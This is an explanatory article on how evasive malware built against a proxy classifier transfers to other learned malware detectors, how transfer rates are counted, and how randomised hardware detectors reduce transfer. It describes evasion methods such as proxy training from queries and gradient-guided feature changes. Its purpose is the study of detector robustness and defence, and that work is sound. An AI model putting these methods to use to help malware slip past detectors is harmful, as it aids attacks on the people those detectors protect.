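# Why evasive malware transfers between classifiers, and how randomness in the detector reduces it

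## Learned malware detectors and evasion through a proxy model

A learned malware detector is a classifier trained on a large collection of labeled programs to label programs malicious or benign. Antivirus products also use signatures, which match known threats but fail once an author changes the malware enough. Learned detectors are one answer to that problem, but an attacker can alter a malicious program until the detector labels it benign. If the altered program still does its original work, it is evasive malware. Evasive malware made against one detector often gets past others that its author never saw, which researchers call transfer. Transfer lets an attacker test evasive malware privately on a proxy model, which stands in for the real detector, before using it against the real one. A detector that gives partly random answers may make this testing less useful, and researchers have tried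 this idea on detectors that monitor the instructions a processor executes.

### From program to label

Classifiers work on numbers, so a detector first converts each program into a list of numbers called features. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) write this step as a mapping φ from a program z to a feature vector x = φ(z). The designer chooses what to measure. Static detectors use a file's contents without running it. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 3.2 million files and represented each file as a vector of 2,568 numbers, which cover byte frequencies, header sizes, text patterns and code signature details, among other things. Android detectors commonly use long lists of yes-or-no entries, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Behavioural detectors use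 a record of what the program does, such as its sequence of API calls (requests to the operating system and its libraries).

The trained model then computes a score from the features, and the detector labels the input as malware if the score is at or above a threshold. The feature vectors that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary, and an input's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold.

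Operators set the threshold largely by how many false alarms they will tolerate. The model published with *EMBER* (2018), an earlier edition of the same benchmark, detects just under 93% of malware at a threshold of 0.871, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of benign files. If the operator tolerates false alarms on up to 1% of benign files, detection rises above 98.2%. The stricter setting helps the attacker because malware only has to score below the threshold to evade detection, and even a file that scores 0.85, near the top of the scale, passes as benign.

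Operators accept this trade-off because benign files are so common. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a ratio of 80 benign files to each malicious one on a typical network. With 100 malicious and 8,000 benign files, a detector that catches 94% of malware with a 1% false-alarm rate raises 94 correct alarms and 80 false ones. At a 0.1% rate, the false alarms drop to eight. Nguyen and colleagues say production systems need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or lower. They also found that researchers in earlier evaluations had commonly made the mistake of choosing the detection threshold on the test data, which requires information no operator has. The threshold should come from separate validation data, although the false-alarm rate in use can then miss its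 target.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false alarms than expected when detecting malicious commands, which are rare among ordinary ones. It still favors having analysts sift through the alarms over risking missed attacks.

### Hardware malware detectors

A hardware malware detector classifies a running program using quantities that the processor can count. *RHMD*, a 2017 paper by Khasawneh, Abu-Ghazaleh and colleagues on how malware evades such detectors and how to harden them, used three sets of features: the frequency of selected instructions, the distances between successive memory addresses, and counts of events such as taken branches. Hardware detectors are appealing because they can stay on permanently with little effect on speed or power, whereas some forms of software monitoring slow a program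 tenfold. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that malware of one family tries to do similar things, whatever its code looks like.

Such a detector divides a program's execution into detection windows and makes one decision per window. Khasawneh and colleagues cite earlier research that found windows of about 10,000 instructions work well. They recorded up to 15 million instructions per program, so one program could produce up to 1,500 decisions. The detector can flag the same malware in some windows and miss it in others.

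The thresholds in this research are far from those of a commercial scanner. Khasawneh and colleagues expect designers to set the threshold near the point of highest accuracy, which they measured on 3,000 malicious and 554 benign programs, roughly the reverse of the mix on a real network. *Stochastic-HMDs* (Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh, 2021) started from a small neural network that caught 92.6% of malware and wrongly flagged 7% of benign programs. With 80 benign programs to each malicious one, about six in seven of its alarms would be false. The experiments can still show how evasion transfers between models, but the percentages may not hold for a detector tuned for everyday use, because a stricter false-alarm limit would move the decision boundary and change how far malware has to move to cross it.

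### Altered programs must still work

An attacker can set any pixel in a photograph to any value from 0 to 255 and still have a photograph, but changes to a program are much more restricted. Pierazzi and colleagues group the restrictions into four kinds. First, the changes must be ones that can actually be made to a program. Second, they must preserve the malicious behaviour, which researchers check with tests because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Third, the altered program should look plausible to a person who inspects it. Fourth, it must withstand any processing that comes before the classifier, such as the removal of code that never runs.

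Attackers also face what the same authors call the inverse feature-mapping problem. With images, an attacker can compute the most damaging change and apply it directly to the pixels. But the mapping from programs to features generally has no inverse, so a promising change to the feature vector may not correspond to any program. Some studies avoid the problem by altering only the vectors. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), for instance, changed the values of 30 numerical features, so its success rates are for altered vectors rather than working malware.

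In practice, an attacker can increase many features but not decrease them. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that on Android, switching an entry from 0 to 1 means adding some code or a permission, while switching it from 1 to 0 may mean removing something the malware needs. *Tarallo* (2025), an attack on behavioural detectors, likewise only adds API calls. Islam and colleagues only allowed the instruction features of their hardware detector to increase.

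A toy detector shows the effect of the restriction. Its score is 3*a* − *b*, where *a* counts an operation common in malware and *b* counts one common in ordinary software, and its threshold is 5. A program with *a* = 4 and *b* = 2 scores 10. The attacker cannot reduce *a* without breaking the program, but raising *b* to 8 lowers the score to 4, and the detector labels the program benign. This works because *b* has a negative weight. If both weights were positive, adding operations could not lower the score. A detector whose score never falls when features increase is called monotonic, and *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that any robust detector amounts to a monotonic one on a suitable set of underlying features.

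For some programs and detectors, evasion is impossible. *Phantomware* (2026) expresses this using V(m), the set of all variants of a malware sample m that keep its function. The attacker needs a variant m′ in V(m) for which the detector's output D(m′) is 0, meaning benign. If D(m′) = 1 for every variant in V(m), no search method will succeed.

Khasawneh and colleagues assume that the attacker wants the malware to run at a reasonable speed, as a sender of bulk spam would. If speed didn't matter, the malware could do its work so slowly, amid so much ordinary activity, that no detector of this type would notice it. They regard this as a limit of anomaly detection in general.

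### What the attacker knows

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the three usual terms for attackers in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. Authors use the last two terms inconsistently, so it is clearer to describe what the attacker can do. The black-box attacker of Islam and colleagues can submit programs to the detector and read its answers. The black-box attacker in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) knows the features but can't submit anything. *Evading Malware Classifiers via Monte Carlo Mutant Feature Discovery* (Boutsikas, Eren and colleagues, 2021) calls an almost identical attacker grey-box.

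An attacker who knows the model has access to its features, learning algorithm and trained parameters, and in the strictest version its training data too. Researchers study this case mainly to find out how badly a detector can fail, but it is sometimes realistic. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) treats it as a practical threat to Magika, a model in the pipeline that screens Gmail attachments.

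An attacker who can only query the model sees its outputs, which may be numerical scores or only labels. Scores are more useful because they show whether a change helped even when the label stays the same. McFadden and colleagues assume the attacker sees only labels, reasoning that real targets seldom reveal more. In the work on hardware detectors, the attacker gets query access by owning a machine with a detector similar to the victim's.

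An attacker who cannot query the detector at all has to rely on outside material, usually a separate collection of labelled programs. Studies still tend to assume that this attacker knows a lot about the detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) notes that in earlier studies the attacker's model uses the same features as the victim's, and differs only in its architecture or in having less training data. A real attacker may have to guess the features, and McFadden and colleagues are among those who test what happens when the guess is wrong.

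### The two-step attack

An attacker who does not have a copy of the detector they want to evade (the target detector) can build a substitute for it (the proxy model). Many papers call these the victim and the surrogate. The attacker then produces malware that evades the proxy model, hoping that the same malware will evade the target.

An attacker with query access submits malicious and benign programs to the target detector and trains the proxy on the labels the detector returns. These labels don't have to be correct, since the proxy should reproduce the target's mistakes too. The attacker then runs both models on new programs and measures how often they give the same label. This share is the agreement rate, which the hardware papers call reverse-engineering effectiveness. Islam and colleagues reached more than 99% against their non-random detector.

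An attacker can also use the agreement rate to infer the detector's unknown settings. Khasawneh and colleagues trained proxies with several window lengths and feature sets against a target that used instruction features over windows of 10,000 instructions. Agreement was highest when the proxy used the same settings as the target, so an attacker could identify them from queries alone.

A proxy's agreement with its target is different from its accuracy, which compares its output with the true labels. Alevcan and colleagues trained a neural network as a proxy on the labels produced by a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote). The proxy was about 74% accurate, and the random forest was 88% accurate. With those accuracies, the two models could agree on anywhere from about 62% to 86% of samples, depending on how far their errors overlap.

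An attacker without query access trains the proxy on independently labelled data instead. Khasawneh and colleagues remark that evasion without queries becomes NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in the worst case. Demontis and colleagues and Boutsikas and colleagues both study attackers who never query the target while preparing their samples, and who rely on the proxy and the target learning similar things from similar data.

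The attacker has full knowledge of the proxy, including its input gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the model's loss (its measure of error) changes as the features change. For a malware sample, the gradient shows which feature changes would push the proxy fastest towards a wrong answer. The attacker looks for such changes that also leave the program working, and keeps the modified samples that the proxy labels benign. The transfer rate is the share of those samples that also evade the target detector, and it depends on how similarly the two models respond to the feature changes.

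Some attacks transfer a general policy for altering malware, not just finished samples. The system of McFadden and colleagues learns such a policy by training against a proxy, then applies it while querying the target. Its success rate reflects both transfer and direct feedback from the target, so it is not a transfer rate in the sense used here.

### Deterministic and randomised detectors

A deterministic detector, such as a neural network with fixed weights, always gives the same answer to the same input. A randomised detector can give different answers to the same input on different runs. The *RHMD* design, for example, switches unpredictably among several detectors while a program executes.

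Islam and colleagues add randomness to a single detector by lowering the circuit's supply voltage without slowing its clock. Some arithmetic operations then finish too late and return wrong results. The fault rate is the share of operations that go wrong. The model's weights stay the same, but its decision boundary shifts from one computation to the next.

Under these definitions, a deterministic detector may still give different answers for the same program if its input changes between runs. This can happen when the input comes from hardware performance counters, which are built into processors and can give different readings each time a program runs. Islam and colleagues avoided this complication by recording instructions with a software tool that produced identical traces every time.

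A detector trained with randomness can still give fixed answers once training ends. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such detector, which combined 16 decision-tree models trained from different random starting points. They also tested a randomised detector, a neural network that drops some of its units at random each time it scores a file. They averaged 16 passes of this network, which makes its answers steadier. For a file close to the threshold, even a small variation can change the verdict from malicious to benign, so a single successful run does not establish that the file will evade the detector again.

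## How a transfer rate is counted

If P is the set of altered samples that the proxy model labels benign and T is the set that the target detector labels benign, the transfer rate is |P ∩ T| / |P|, the fraction of samples in P that are also in T. The rate excludes samples that fail against the proxy, because an attacker who tests privately would not send them.

Many papers use other denominators, often under the name "attack success rate", so the same experiment can produce quite different figures. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and finds no standard way of evaluating them. Its guidance, like most published work on the subject, concerns image classifiers, and parts of it need adapting for malware.

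### One experiment, six figures

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 malware samples. Before the alteration, the proxy detects all of them and the target misses 80. Afterwards, 800 samples evade the proxy, and 480 of those also evade the target, including 60 that the target missed before. The proxy still detects the other 200. The target misses 20 of these, all of which it also missed before the alteration.

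The transfer rate is 480/800, or 60%. But the target already missed 60 of these samples before they were altered, so the alteration didn't cause them to evade it. Without them, the rate is 420/740, or 56.8%.

Of the 1,000 altered samples, 500 evade the target, so the evasion rate over all samples is 50%. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) also divides by all submitted files, and Wang, Ge and colleagues count the target's errors on every altered image, whether or not it fooled the proxy. This rate reflects the attack's success against the proxy as well as transfer. If an attack got only 400 samples past the proxy and 300 of those past the target, its transfer rate would be 75%, but its evasion rate could be as low as 30%.

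The malware papers *MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) and *PhantomCall* (2026) divide the number of successful evasions by the number of samples that the target detected before any alteration. Here that gives 420/920, or 45.7%. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) divides the number of inputs that fool both models by the total number of inputs, which gives 480/1,000, or 48%.

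Other researchers report the fall in detection. The target caught 92% of the samples before the alteration and 50% after it, a fall of 42 percentage points. Islam and colleagues define transferability as the transfer rate, but they report the result for their deterministic detector as a drop in detection from around 92% to around 24%. Converting that drop into a transfer rate requires knowing how many samples evaded the proxy. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) accepts either a success rate or a loss of performance as a measure of transferability, so readers can't tell from the word alone which one a paper used.

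| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer rate | 480 / 800 | 60% |
| Transfer rate, leaving out samples the target already missed | 420 / 740 | 56.8% |
| Evasion rate over all samples | 500 / 1,000 | 50% |
| Samples that evade both models, over all samples | 480 / 1,000 | 48% |
| New evasions, over samples the target first detected | 420 / 920 | 45.7% |
| Fall in detection | 92% − 50% | 42 points |

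*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing only on inputs that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. McFadden and colleagues did this for Android malware, keeping only samples that all their classifiers detected. This avoids counting malware that the detectors already missed before the attack, but it also excludes the malware that is hardest to detect. McFadden and colleagues report a 63.8% misclassification rate for malware from 2022 under their main labelling rule, so the remaining samples may be a small and unusually recognisable share of all malware.

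A low transfer rate can mean that the proxy is a poor guide to the target, or that the target is hard to fool with any attack. To help separate these explanations, Wang, Zheng and colleagues also divide the success rate of the transferred attack by that of the same attack built directly on the target. If a direct attack got 690 of the 920 detected samples past the target, the normalised figure would be 420/690, or 61%.

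### Agreement between the models

In the example, the proxy and the target agree on 920 of the 1,000 unaltered samples, or 92%. They agree on 66% of the altered samples, where both label 480 as benign and 180 as malware. Researchers normally measure agreement on unaltered samples, but the attacker alters samples to make the proxy misclassify them. High agreement on unaltered samples therefore does not guarantee a high transfer rate.

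The mix of programs also affects the agreement rate. Islam and colleagues used 3,000 malicious and 600 benign programs, and their deterministic detector would label about 78% of a test set with that mix as malware. If the researcher counted one decision per program, a proxy that labeled every program as malware would agree with the detector about 78% of the time. That proxy would be useless to the attacker because no altered sample would ever evade it, so it would have no transfer rate. Separate agreement rates for malicious and benign programs would expose such a proxy.

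### What else moves the figure

The transfer rate depends directly on the target's threshold. Suppose the operator in the example raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and 560 of the 800 samples now get through instead of 480. The transfer rate rises from 60% to 70%, although the attacker has changed nothing. Comparing two targets' transfer rates therefore means little unless both targets run at the same false-alarm rate.

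The attacker can also be stricter about what counts as evading the proxy. If they keep only the 500 samples that score well below the proxy's threshold, and 400 of those evade the target, the transfer rate is 80%, but 80 fewer samples evade the target than before. An attacker who has one chance with each sample might prefer the higher rate, while one who can send every sample would prefer the larger number of evasions.

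Researchers set another threshold when they decide which files to call malware. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many such engines. When they required four, their attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They attribute the rise to better proxies and to a larger test set, which grew because all the detectors caught more of the malware. The success rate also varied with the malware's age. It was 70.0% on malware from the year of the target's training data and 95.4% on malware from three years later. The attack could make up to twenty queries per sample, so these aren't transfer rates, but the same choices would affect a transfer rate.

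#### Files that no longer work

Files broken by the alteration can distort the transfer rate. Suppose 800 samples evade the proxy, of which 700 still work and 100 are broken. If 400 of the working files and 80 of the broken ones also evade the target, the rate across all files is 480/800, or 60%. Excluding the broken files gives 400/700, or 57%, and counting them as failures gives 400/800, or 50%.

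The correction can be much larger than that. Song and colleagues altered 50 malware samples with two sets of tools and compared their behaviour in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspect files. After a single change, 36.8% of the files from one toolset still behaved as before, against 96.4% from the other. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of Android attacks, describes preserving behaviour as "far from being solved". *PhantomCall* reports both the success rate and the share of successful evasions that keep their original behaviour, so a reader can combine the two.

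Some programs behave differently from run to run, which makes it harder to check whether an altered program still behaves like the original. *Tarallo* ran each original and each altered program five times and found that the alterations preserved behaviour in 89% of cases. Run-to-run variation may explain some of the remaining cases. A researcher who runs each version only once can't tell this variation from damage caused by the alterations.

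Wang, Ge and colleagues describe a related problem in image studies, several of which test altered images at a numerical precision that an ordinary image file can't store. They recommend saving each image in a standard format before testing it. The corresponding practice for malware is to build the altered program, run it, and extract its features again.

#### The strength of the attack

A very heavy alteration can fool many models that have little in common. Image researchers often let each colour value change by up to 16 steps out of 255. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that changes this large can spoil the picture, and a high success rate is then little evidence that the models share a weakness. They limit changes to 4 steps in their main test.

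They also test whether the attack can produce one particular wrong label, which random changes seldom do. This test can't be used on a detector with two labels, because "benign" is the only wrong label it can give malware. Instead, the attack can be compared with random changes. McFadden and colleagues ran a version of their attack that chose at random from the same permitted changes. Within twenty queries, 59.4% of samples evaded the target, against 78.8% for the learned version, so most of the attack's success did not require learning from a proxy.

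The size of an alteration is harder to express for programs than for pictures, but researchers can report it. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) calls the raw evasion rate insufficient for judging tools that alter malware, and also measures how much the files grow.

Computing time is another part of an attack's strength. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) note that researchers usually compare transfer attacks after an equal number of optimisation steps. A real attacker is more likely to have a fixed amount of time. When Suya and colleagues gave the attacks equal time instead, some took more steps and reached higher success rates. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ask researchers to report the computing resources used.

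#### The proxy and its training data

The proxy determines which samples enter the count. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, the tool Pesidious alters only files that its own classifier flags as malicious. It tried to alter more files than tools built around the EMBER model did, because its classifier flagged a much larger share of the original samples. The success rates for the two kinds of tool are therefore measured on different sets of malware.

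A proxy copies the target more closely when it shares the target's training data. In Islam and colleagues' experiment, sharing that data raised the agreement rate from 75.5% to 86.0% at one noise level. McFadden and colleagues avoided this advantage by splitting each year's data in half, with one half for the proxies and the other for the targets.

A researcher can also inflate the rate by trying ten proxies and publishing the best result. An attacker would have to choose a proxy before learning how well its samples evade the target. The average over all ten is fairer, unless the researcher can name a rule that would have picked the best proxy in advance.

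### The transfer matrix

When researchers have several models, they can use each one as the proxy against all the others and arrange the results in a transfer matrix. Each row stands for the model that the attacker used to prepare the samples, and each column for the model that has to classify them. Song and colleagues fill each cell with the share of samples evading the row's model that also evade the column's model, which is the transfer rate. A small matrix with invented numbers might look like this:

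| Proxy | Samples that evade it | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 100% | 60% | 15% |
| B | 700 | 85% | 100% | 20% |
| C | 40 | 30% | 35% | 100% |

The matrix need not be symmetric. Samples made against B evade A 85% of the time, but samples made against A evade B only 60% of the time. With the diagonal excluded, B is the best proxy because its row has the highest average (52.5%), and C is the hardest target because its column has the lowest (17.5%). Both averages depend on which models the researcher included. For example, adding a near-copy of A would make A look like a much better proxy, even though A itself had not changed.

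Each row also has its own denominator. The 35% from C to B is 14 samples out of 40, so the usual 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. For the 60% from A to B, with 800 samples, the margin is about 3.4 points. These margins are too narrow if many samples come from the same malware family, because related samples tend to succeed or fail together.

If the denominator is only the samples that evade the proxy, the diagonal is 100% by definition when the proxy and the target are the same deterministic model. If the denominator is all altered samples, the diagonal shows the attack's success rate against its own proxy. Wang, Ge and colleagues include that cell in their averages. In their results, a basic attack prepared on one image model and tested on 13 models and defences averages 27.7%, including 99.6% against the proxy itself, or 21.7% without the proxy. A more elaborate attack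 on the same proxy averages 67.9%, or 65.4% without the proxy, so transfer rates for the same set of models can differ greatly between attacks.

McFadden and colleagues built a much larger matrix. They combined seven classifiers, three feature sets and two training periods into 42 kinds of model, and tested all 1,764 pairings of proxy and target. Each proxy and target had separate training data, so even the diagonal, where both used the same classifier design and features, measured transfer between separately trained models. The transfer rate there was 59.4% for finished samples.

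An average over such a matrix is little help in predicting whether a particular file will evade an unseen classifier. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular altered input would fool an unseen model. An attacker with much to lose from each failure would care about predicting the result for a single file as much as about the average.

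### Averages over runs

Against a randomised detector, each sample has a probability of evasion. Let *q*ᵢ be the probability that a single run of the target labels sample *i* benign. If *n* samples evade the proxy, the transfer rate becomes the average

(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) / *n*.

A researcher estimates each *q*ᵢ by running the target on the same sample many times. Twenty independent runs leave a standard error of up to 11 percentage points for one sample, although the average over hundreds of samples is much more precise. If the proxy is also randomised, the researcher has to say how many of its runs a sample must evade to be counted.

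The average can hide very different behaviour. Imagine three targets, each with a transfer rate of 60% on 800 samples:

- A fixed target always misses the same 480 samples and always catches the other 320.
- An independent target misses every sample with a probability of 60%, and decides afresh each time.
- A switching target chooses one of two models for the whole test, and the models miss 90% and 30% of the samples.

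The fixed target's overall rate never changes between runs. The independent target's rate has a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, because chance differences among the 800 samples largely cancel out, while the switching target's has a standard deviation of 30 points. The independent target therefore looks almost as steady as the fixed one, even though any sample it rejects might evade it on another try. Researchers should report both how much the overall rate varies between runs and how the samples' individual probabilities of evasion are distributed.

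A study of a randomised detector needs to repeat both the training and the tests, and to keep the two sets of results separate, because they measure different kinds of variation. McFadden and colleagues repeated everything, including the data splits and the training, with ten random seeds and gave 95% confidence intervals, which show how much the result depends on one particular set of models. Islam and colleagues repeated each test of detection accuracy 50 times to measure the noise in the detector itself. The standard deviation grew until half of the arithmetic operations were faulty, then shrank.

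It also becomes harder to exclude malware that the target already missed. Suppose a randomised target misses each unaltered sample with a probability of 8%. There is no longer a fixed group of 80 missed samples to exclude. If a researcher runs the target ten times and keeps only the samples it detects every time, chance alone will remove about 57% of the samples, since 0.92¹⁰ is roughly 0.43, and those removed will be no different from those kept.

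It is better to keep all the samples and report the average probability of evasion before and after the alteration. The probability before the alteration serves as a baseline, which matters because noise can make a detector miss more malware of every kind. Islam and colleagues found that measured transfer rose with the fault rate, which they attribute to the detector losing accuracy when faults become too common. Without a baseline, a reader can't tell how much of such a rise comes from the alteration.

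### One decision, a whole program, or several attempts

The transfer rate for single decisions may be very different from the rate for complete programs. A program may have to evade a hardware detector in every detection window to remain unnoticed. If the detector labels each window benign with a probability of 60%, independently of the others, the program evades ten windows in a row only 0.6% of the time. At the same 60% rate per decision, an attacker who needs just one success in ten attempts, each judged by a single decision, succeeds 99.99% of the time.

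Real windows are rarely independent, because a program often repeats the same activity. The rate for whole programs therefore has to be measured on whole programs, and it depends on the rule that combines the decisions for individual windows into one. Raising the alarm at the first suspicious window catches more malware but also causes more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window and 1,500 independent windows, about 78% of benign programs would set off at least one alarm. A rule that requires several suspicious windows would cause fewer false alarms but make evasion easier.

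Detection time also matters, since malware may do its damage before the detector catches it. Islam and colleagues count the windows from a program's start to its detection. Their deterministic detector found 85.7% of unaltered malware within 500 windows. Applying the same measure to evasive malware would show whether an alteration prevents detection or only delays it.

If an attacker gets repeated attempts, a study has to state how many and whether the attacker can change the sample between them. When the proxy and the target had different designs, McFadden and colleagues recorded a rate of 44.7% for finished samples transferred to the target, and 87.4% for an attack that could query the target up to twenty times. The second attack also adapted to the target's answers, so the extra attempts alone don't explain the difference.

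### The ceiling on agreement

Randomness also limits how high an agreement rate can go. Suppose that for every input, the target gives its usual answer 90% of the time and a rarer answer 10% of the time. Two runs of the target then agree 82% of the time, because both give the usual answer 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both give the rarer one 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). A proxy that has learned the usual answer for every input agrees with a single run of the target 90% of the time, and no proxy can do better on average.

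If the target gives its rarer answer to input *i* with probability *r*ᵢ, a copy can match it on that input with probability at most 1 − *r*ᵢ. The maximum expected agreement over a whole test set is therefore one minus the average of *r*ᵢ. Two runs of the target agree on input *i* with probability 1 − 2*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ), so a deterministic copy that always gives the target's more common answer can score higher than a second run of the target.

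A researcher can't calculate the ceiling from the agreement between two runs alone. Suppose a target gives fixed answers to 80% of inputs and chooses between two answers with equal probability on the other 20%. The average of *r*ᵢ is again 10%, so the ceiling is again 90%, but two runs now agree 90% of the time instead of 82%. To find the ceiling, the researcher has to query the target repeatedly on each input and estimate how often the rarer answer appears.

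An agreement rate of 90% may therefore mean that the proxy matches the target as closely as any proxy could. Comparing the proxy with the target's most common answer over many runs can show this, because a perfect copy would then score 100%. This matters for defence because noise can lower the measured agreement without making the proxy any worse. Noise can also corrupt the labels the attacker uses to train the proxy, which may make the proxy itself worse.

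The fault rate of a hardware detector doesn't give the ceiling either, because many faulty operations may leave the final label unchanged. But Islam and colleagues tested both proxies against the same detector, at the same fault rate and on the same test data, and one of them reached 86.0% agreement. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling was therefore at least 86.0%, so it can't explain why the other proxy reached only 75.5%.

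## How often evasive malware transfers between deterministic detectors

Published transfer rates between deterministic malware detectors range from about 4% to more than 80%. The studies differ in their detectors, attacks, malware and the denominators used to calculate the rates. The largest study, by McFadden and colleagues, is the most useful starting point because it changes one thing at a time.

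### Finished samples and learned policies

McFadden and colleagues used a collection of 224,965 Android apps, about 10% of them malware. Their seven classifiers include linear models, a random forest, several neural networks, and DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Two of the three feature sets have 10,000 or more yes-or-no entries, and the third has 379.

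Researchers tested transfer in two ways with their attack, REPLICANT. In the first, the attack altered each sample until it evaded the proxy detector, and the researchers then tested the finished sample on the target detector. In the second, the attack used the policy it had learned against the proxy to alter each sample, querying the target up to twenty times along the way.

| Difference between proxy and target | Finished samples that evade | Evasion with a learned policy | Average queries with the policy |
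|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training data only | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Training data from different years | 59.4% | 96.6% | 3.6 |
| Type of classifier | 44.7% | 87.4% | 5.8 |
| Feature set | 42.5% | 78.8% | 7.6 |
| Type of classifier and feature set | 41.3% | 73.0% | 8.5 |
| All pairings | 43.3% | 78.8% | 7.4 |

Even when the proxy and the target had the same design and features, about 40% of the finished samples failed to evade the target. Training the two models on data from different years made no difference. Using a different type of classifier lowered the success rate by about 15 percentage points and using a different feature set lowered it by about 17, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. Changing both lowered it by 18 points, hardly more than changing either one.

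For the policies, a different feature set did reduce transfer more than a different classifier (18 points against 9). McFadden and colleagues attribute this to what the policy can observe. A policy trained with the 379 features has only learned changes that affect a small part of what a detector with more features measures. When a policy trained with more features attacks a detector that uses the 379, many of its changes don't affect anything the detector measures.

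The policy's advantage comes partly from having more attempts. It needed about two queries to overtake the finished samples when only the classifier differed, and about three on average, so an attacker with a single attempt would gain little or nothing from it. Even random changes, with the same twenty queries, outperformed the finished samples by 16 points across all pairings.

Results also differ widely between targets, which the averages don't show. When the classifier and the features both differed, only 4.2% of finished samples evaded DRMD, and the policy reached 41.1%. Both differ in 1,008 of the 1,764 pairings, so these pairings have the most influence on the overall average.

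The denominator is limited to malware that every classifier initially detected, but McFadden and colleagues don't say whether it includes finished samples that failed to evade the proxy. If it does, the true transfer rates are somewhat higher. The difference is probably small, because the policy evades a separately trained copy of the proxy 96.6% of the time and should seldom fail against the proxy itself.

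### A stronger attack on the proxy

Alevcan and colleagues compared two attacks using a single pair of models, a neural-network proxy and a random-forest target. The first attack changes every feature once, in the direction that raises the proxy's loss. The second takes ten smaller steps and recalculates the direction after each. Both attacks were tested with the same eight limits on how far any one feature may move, between 0.01 and 0.20 standard deviations.

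The single-step attack transferred better than the ten-step attack at every limit, even though the ten-step attack searches more thoroughly. The best success rates were 52.9% for the single-step attack and 45.2% for the ten-step attack.

These success rates are the target's error rates on 1,195 altered feature vectors, about half of them from benign files. They include the 11.8% of files that the random forest already got wrong, so the single-step attack's 18.9% at the smallest limit is only about 7 points above the starting error. The figures for malware alone are more useful here. At the limit where the single-step attack did best, it reduced detection from 89.3% to 47.5%, and the ten-step attack reduced it to 56.4%. All these results are for altered vectors, and working malware might transfer less.

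Alevcan and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack adapts too closely to the proxy. If so, it should fool the proxy more often than the single-step attack but lose that advantage on the target. Their published numbers don't show this. Their transferability score is the target's error rate divided by the proxy's, and the scores imply a proxy error rate of about 66% for both attacks at all eight limits. This contradicts their statement that the proxy's error rate rises with the limit.

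Under the same limit, the ten-step attack also changed the vectors about 21% less overall than the single-step attack. At a limit of 0.10, its changes were about as large as those of a single-step attack with a limit of 0.078. The nearest single-step result, at 0.075, is a transfer rate of 38.9%, compared with 36.2% for the ten-step attack. Comparing changes of similar size therefore shrinks the gap from 9 points to under 3. A similar comparison at the largest limit still leaves a gap of almost 8 points, so size explains only part of the difference.

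The reported significance test (*p* < 0.002) compares the two attacks across the eight limits. But every comparison uses the same two trained models and the same test files, so the test can't show whether the single-step attack would also do better with another proxy and target.

### The same detectors with different generators

Earlier work on Windows malware found both the highest and some of the lowest transfer rates. Song and colleagues measured transfer among two research classifiers and three commercial antivirus products. The classifiers were the EMBER model, which applies decision trees to 2,350 features, and MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. More than 80% of the samples that evaded one classifier also evaded the other, but transfer between the classifiers and the commercial products was below 7%.

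When Song and colleagues ran the attack directly against the commercial products, between 32% and 48% of samples evaded detection. They also reduced each successful sample to the changes it needed to evade detection. One kind of change accounted for most evasions of both EMBER and MalConv, while the commercial products were sensitive to other kinds. This would explain why the same samples evaded both classifiers despite their different inputs and designs.

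Transfer to commercial products is low, even though their strict false-alarm limits should make them easier to evade. One possible explanation is that they also use signatures. Song and colleagues looked at which changes worked and inferred that one of the three products relies mainly on signatures, while the other two make more use of machine learning. Transfer was relatively high between those two.

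In *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (2023), Kozák, Jureček and colleagues compared that generator, MAB-Malware, with their own. They used a tree-based classifier trained on EMBER data as the proxy and MalConv as the target, with a test set of 2,000 malware files. They also ran a version of their generator that picked its changes at random, and submitted all the resulting files to eight antivirus products through VirusTotal.

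| Generator | Evasion of the tree-based proxy | Evasion of MalConv | Average evasion of eight antivirus products |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 76.12% | 60.1% | 2.61% |
| Kozák and colleagues, learned | 53.84% | 11.41% | 2.31% |
| Kozák and colleagues, random | 36.88% | 7.65% | 11.65% |

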